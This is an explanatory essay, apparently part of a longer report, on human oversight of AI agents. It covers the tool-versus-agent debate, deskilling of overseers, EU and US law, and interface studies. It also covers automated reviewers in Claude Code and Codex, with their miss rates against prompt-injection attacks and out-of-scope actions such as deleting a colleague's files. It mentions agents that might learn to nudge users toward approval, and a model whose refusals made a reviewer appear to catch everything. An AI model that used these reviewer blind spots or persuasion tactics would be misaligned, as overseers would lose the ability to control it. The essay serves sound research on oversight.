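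The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said the assistant had not influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. But the writers couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and even a rejected suggestion could determine what they wrote about. For example, two writers who disliked what they read wrote counterarguments to it.

In the larger set of sessions, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with about four times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds when counting only text that people had typed themselves. Part of this correlation must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun. Someone already writing about bullying would see more suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing.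 People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to *agenda-setting*, news organisations' influence over which issues people think about, regardless of what they conclude. A suggestion-only agent sets an agenda whenever it selects what to flag. The treasurer may judge every flag correctly and still spend the year on formulas, because her agent is good at finding faulty ones, while nobody asks whether the charity should be renting its office.

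### The dispute over "tool" AI

People argued about whether advice-only AI is safer long before these products existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI smarter than people. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

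*Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but leaves the driver free to ignore them.

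This case for tools is strongest when someone has specified the goal badly. *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering that finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If killing everyone scored higher, an agent would do it, while a tool would only display the plan, and the user would see the mistake in the goal and refuse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that this design sounds simple only in ordinary language. Someone still has to build the parts that find plans and explain them, and each can go wrong:

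- No system could examine every possible plan for, say, developing a medicine. It would show the plans that its search method happened to find, so the builders' choice of method would partly determine the user's options.
- An explanation may be impossible to check. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, scientists might have to take the prediction on trust.
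- Requiring the system to give people accurate or satisfying explanations makes it choose its words for their effect on the reader. A system scored on whether its predictions come true could announce that a charity was about to fail, and be right because the announcement drove away the donors.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what human approval gains but had made little progress in stating it precisely, though he did not conclude that approval is worthless.

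Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Even if tools were safer, a company or country that restricted itself to them would fall behind competitors that used agents. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down, which is expensive in a business such as high-speed trading. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next, while a tool has to learn from what people give it.

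Later events support parts of all three arguments. Language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict text, which is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent, so systems can become very capable before they act on anything. But developers then gave those models write access and trained them to complete tasks, which is consistent with Branwen's argument. In Claude Code, for example, an automated reviewer recently replaced permission prompts. The bargaining players' preference for the advisor over the delegate suggests that users don't always want systems to act for them.

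Karnofsky's argument holds for a budget assistant wherever the treasurer can see the harm in the preview. She can check a formula that way, but probably not a forecast of next year's donations that draws on hundreds of figures. Yudkowsky's point about explanations applies to the forecast. His fear of a system that outwits its readers concerns AI far more capable than a budget assistant needs to be.

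A milder version of that problem can arise in ordinary products if developers train an agent on users' approvals. Suppose the agent can present the same edit with either a confident one-line summary or a list of three doubtful assumptions. If the treasurer accepts the confident version more often, training will favour that version, even though the edit is the same. Feng and colleagues warn that agents might learn to nudge users towards approval in this way.

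### Whether overseers lose their skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the danger grows over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person has to know the work, think critically about it and keep track of what is happening. People maintain these abilities by doing the work, which the agent takes over, so they are least prepared for the rare failures that the agent cannot handle. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, writing about operators of automated industrial plants.

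Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired or unskilled reviewers approve plausible work too readily, developers use those approvals to train or evaluate the next version of the agent, and the agent gets better at producing work that such reviewers approve.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The comparison with search engines is more reasonable for simple flags, which the treasurer can look up and judge one at a time, than for agents with write access.

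Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. These would help, but a reviewer needs the same skills that are fading to use them, and a wrong explanation can bias the reviewer's judgment toward it. The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce them if people prefer agreeable, confident answers to ones that make them think.

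The most direct evidence they cite comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies. The system marks possible growths on the screen and leaves the decision to the doctor, so it is a suggestion-only design. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

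Much of the other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote without one. This may only reflect less effort at the time. Surveys have linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but they can't be used to establish which causes which. Older research on automation does show that people become less aware of what a system is doing when they only monitor it. The evidence makes a gradual loss of skill plausible. A convincing test would randomly assign people to work with or without an agent for months, then compare how many planted errors they caught.

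If the argument is right, the form of a suggestion matters as well as the lack of write access. A treasurer stays in practice if the agent only flags a faulty formula, because she still has to repair it herself. If the agent stages the change, she only has to recognise a correct repair, and after a few years she may find even that difficult.

### How the law treats advice

European law sometimes treats a decision as made by someone other than the person who signed it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A person who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of their score, but it would not reveal how it weighted the information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

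In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's interpretation would leave a gap in this protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced, and the agency that did know would not count as having made a decision.

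The ruling's test is close to whether $D(a)=a$. The ruling did not define how strongly a decision must rely on a suggestion, and it concerns decisions about people, so it would not cover an agent that corrects a budget. It could matter to a German charity that bought scores from an outside company to rank applicants for hardship grants and refused nearly everyone below a certain score. A charity that calculated the scores itself could not avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. European data-protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

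Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more directly with the person who receives the advice. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides recommendations.

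These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to make oversight possible, but oversight can be possible without evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for containing little about whether people can realistically do what the rules require of them at each decision.

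US law gives software companies a reason to make medical advice checkable. Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, expects companies to explain in plain language what data and methods the software uses. It doubts that professionals can do such a review when a decision is urgent.

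This condition is harder to meet with a language model, because the reason it gives for a recommendation may not be what produced the recommendation. A doctor can still check whether the advice is sound by comparing it with the patient's record and medical guidelines, but that doesn't show how the software arrived at it.

The FDA has also changed its position on software that gives doctors a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance generally did not exempt software from device rules if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, partly because of automation bias. In the revised guidance of January 2026, the agency says it does not intend to enforce those rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Adding inappropriate options would give a doctor little extra freedom. But the software's developers now have to judge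 when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single recommendation may not know that another was possible.

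## Designs meant to improve review, and automated reviewers

To address careless review, some designers change what the human reviewer sees or has to do, and others give most of the reviewing to a second AI system. These changes can make reviewers faster or more confident without helping them catch more mistakes, so it matters which of these a study measured. The table summarises tests of four designs that keep the human reviewer.

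| Design | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals accepted | Time | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | No change | Slightly more | Less | More confident, even when wrong |
| Ask for a written reason for each decision | More | No clear change | More | Not reported |
| Make people think before they see the AI's answer | More | Possibly slightly fewer | Not reported | More complex to use |
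| Let users set rules in advance | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

### Listing requirements and assumptions

Agents that carry out long tasks usually show a *trace*, a running account of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using the trace of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

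In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed the estimate. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

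The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to its evidence, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's steps looked reasonable, much as some developers judge an agent's work by its plan.

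In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace.

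Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The green ticks may have contributed, because they repeated the agent's own account and appeared even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

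The list of assumptions could still be useful because it can prompt users to apply knowledge the agent lacks. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Listing that assumption would have given the others a chance to correct it.

### Asking for a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people judge suggestions better when they have to explain their decisions. Students in a data science course at a US university wrote short research proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed: a made-up theory with false references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results and an unsuitable structure.

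The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion with a click, and 64 to also write a brief reason each time. Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing reasons therefore made students better at distinguishing flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more likely to reject suggestions.

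Extra clicks alone did not help. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did so. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who wrote reasons.

Many of the students' reasons were thin, such as "worth adding". Only 14 of the students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false. More objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and these students might well have accepted a false theory that supported their argument. Tao and colleagues also cannot say whether writing the reasons itself helped, or whether being asked for reasons slowed students down or hinted that some suggestions were bad.

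Writing reasons takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. If the same effects held for the treasurer's agent, whose suggestions are wrong 10% of the time, she would spend about 37 extra minutes on 100 suggestions and reject between two and three more bad ones. That is about 15 minutes for each additional bad suggestion she catches, which is worth it to stop an edit that would hide a deficit but not one that would misalign a column. A sensible design would therefore ask for reasons only where a mistake would do serious harm.

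### Thinking before seeing the advice

Tao and colleagues built on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) that tested *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people's quick judgements so that they think for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion immediately. In others, they had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

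When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the AI's bad advice lowered the share by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing restored 19 of them. On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the AI's top replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

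Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so an improvement of 19 points on those should have raised the total by nearly five points. Cognitive forcing probably led people to get slightly fewer questions right when the AI was correct.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could therefore end up with one that lets more of the AI's mistakes through.

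### Proposals that people can check

An agent can also make the reviewer's task easier by proposing changes that are easier to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include the difficulty of checking in a model of when people accept a proposal:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is what the user would gain from the change, and $d$ is how far the change departs from what the user has now. The function $g$ converts that distance into a burden of checking, $\rho$ is how much that burden deters this user, and $\kappa$ is how decisively the user responds. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, so a result of zero becomes 50%.

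Suppose the treasurer's agent can either repair one formula or rebuild the whole budget. The table uses invented gains and distances, with $\kappa=1$, $\rho=0.75$ and $g(d)=d^2$.

| Proposal | Gain | Distance | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one formula | 3 | 1 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Rebuild the budget at once | 10 | 4 | 12% | 1.2 |
| Rebuild it in four separate steps | 2.5 each | 1 each | 85% each | 8.5 in total |

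The complete rebuild is the most valuable change, but the treasurer will probably refuse it because she cannot check it. Splitting it into four steps helps a lot, as long as each step is useful on its own, but splitting it into 200 would bring back approval fatigue, which this model does not include.

The model also implies that an agent can learn from refusals. The proposals that reveal most about how much a user is willing to check are more likely to be refused than accepted, so an agent that only maximises acceptance will avoid them. In simulations where checking was hard, a planner that accounted for this reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best simpler method. It had no advantage when checking was easy.

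All the users were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the formula predicts. Real users may accept proposals they cannot check. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues in interviews that they did this in unfamiliar areas. For such users, smaller proposals would help mainly by making mistakes easier to catch.

### Deciding in advance

Letting people make a decision once may spare them the fatigue of making it repeatedly. Yan tried this with 35 of the people who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Before the day began, they set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

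The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the participants who wrote them blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve each action. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test that. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

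Software could instead learn a user's preferences from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked people whether they would let an imaginary assistant share particular information in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. They built a system that predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

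The system was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the 26% of requests where it was most confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of the person's decisions, and 77.7% when it had the person's answers to one to four earlier queries. But 69% of the decisions in the data were to allow sharing, so always guessing "allow" would have beaten the version with no record. The researchers tested only decisions that people had marked "always" or "never", and left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again.

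The system predicted people's choices less accurately when their willingness to share varied between areas of life. It was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely for travel and health but not for finance or shopping.

Even a system that perfectly predicts a user's choices can repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed some information, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would share the information too, and the user would no longer get a prompt that might reveal the mistake.

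### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer judges whether an action is safe and whether the user authorised it. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it at its introduction, the process has five steps:

1. Ordinary software lets through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can reverse the change. It also lets through actions that the user has specifically allowed.
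2. The remaining actions go to the reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read.
3. The reviewer makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and blocks it if in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes a final decision.
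5. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

More than 20 rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared work. The reviewer is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a request from the treasurer for help tidying last year's receipts should not authorise deleting them.

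Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds what the agent has read, because that material may contain hidden instructions from strangers. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4471, the reviewer cannot see the list that shows whose job that is.

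OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In an example based on use within OpenAI, Codex took 10,000 actions:

- It took 9,280 inside the sandbox, without review.
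- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked 7.
- After four of the blocks, Codex found another way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI reports that sessions with automated review stop for human approval about 200 times less often. This is much more convenient, but neither that figure nor the reviewer's approval rate of about 99% measures how many dangerous actions got through. Similarly, users' 97% approval rate doesn't measure how carefully they review.

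### Error rates

Anthropic measured both kinds of mistake in March. The table compares the quick decision in step 3 with the complete process.

| Test | Quick decision | Complete process |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, out of 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, out of 1,000 constructed attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

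The second look prevents most false alarms but lets more bad actions through. Anthropic counts the blocks in the first row as false alarms. The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

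Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless actions. If all 48 blocks went to a person as alerts, five out of six would be false alarms, and that person might soon stop reading them. Sending the blocks to the agent avoids this, because the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which the agent went too far. It caught 99.3% of constructed attacks that tried to make the agent run harmful code, reveal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whose reviewer is better. OpenAI says its reviewer doesn't guarantee security and offers no real protection against an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

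Outside researchers have found failures in both products. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic brought in, found attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested whether hidden instructions could make the agents do serious harm. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so almost all of the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

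### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting records from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

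This evidence comes from real projects, where people have something to lose, and the difference appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But users chose whether to turn on auto mode instead of being assigned to it, so this was not an experiment. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced, worked on different projects or kept better backups. They may also have used it for longer and riskier tasks, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

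The restriction to flagged sessions is a separate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious unrequested harm. Suppose also that the safety system flags all 24 in both modes but flags more harmless sessions in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 24 | 24 |
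| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

These numbers reproduce Anthropic's result exactly, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. A difference in the opposite direction could hide a larger benefit. Anthropic could settle much of this by reporting harm as a share of all sessions. To show that auto mode caused a difference, it would need to randomly assign users to the two modes and use graders who don't know which mode each session used.

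### Wishes that nobody stated

The strongest evidence against automated review comes from requests that leave out a detail. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but doesn't say whose files. According to the researchers' answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files. When an agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, the reviewer approved.

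Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. None of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, and Claude Code's reviewer never received those rules either. Under Anthropic's instructions, however, the agent's own choices are unauthorised until the user agrees. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked many more of these actions.

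The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only files that belonged to the user and to a particular project. On the same 132 actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. Using stronger models did not reliably improve the results. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer whenever it had to reason about an action. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the model appeared to miss almost nothing.

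Clear instructions helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none of the three proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

Some weaknesses remained even after the rules were clear. Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually because it considered the possible damage small. Reviewers that could not see what the agent had read also struggled with commands that identified a job only by number. In a test of nine models using the same checking procedure, showing them what the agent had read cut their miss rate on such commands from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds this material to protect its reviewer from instructions that strangers may have hidden in it, but this also makes the agent's honest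 mistakes harder to catch.

These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates are much higher than a typical user should expect. The researchers also took the added sentences from their answer key. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, and the people in Yan's study mostly put off such decisions when they could have made them in advance.

### The dispute over replacing the human reviewer

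Supporters of automated review argue that the realistic alternative is a distracted person. Anthropic's test supports this, since the 1,053 people in it caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Review also happens only if people leave it on. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, so it can restore some of the review that users had removed.

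Supporters also argue that fewer prompts free people to make larger decisions, such as whether a plan is sensible. Users often reject plans, and Wu and colleagues cite interruptions by experienced users. Both fit this argument, but no experiment has shown that people who get fewer prompts make better decisions about plans.

One objection is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. In each product that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and the reviewer came from the same company, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. Shi and colleagues had already found that two companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. In the test with nine models, however, miss rates on the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%, so choosing a different model can help but doesn't solve the problem. Missing information seems to have mattered more than shared blind spots.

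Another objection is that users know things they never write down. The treasurer knows, unlike an automated reviewer, that a donor asked to remain anonymous or that the trustees have not yet approved a figure. Manual approval lets her use that knowledge only if she reads the request and it includes the relevant detail. Yang and colleagues did not test how many of the forbidden actions people would have caught, so their study does not show that people would have done better.

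The last objection is that approving actions, however tedious, keeps people informed about what the agent is doing. Someone who sees only three requests out of 720 has little reason to learn which files the agent uses or what it normally does. If skills fade without practice, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, that person will also be less able to judge the few requests that remain. None of the tests of automated review lasted long enough to measure this.

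By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that other people depend on. To follow that advice, users must notice when a routine session has become high-stakes and turn manual approval back on before the agent acts.
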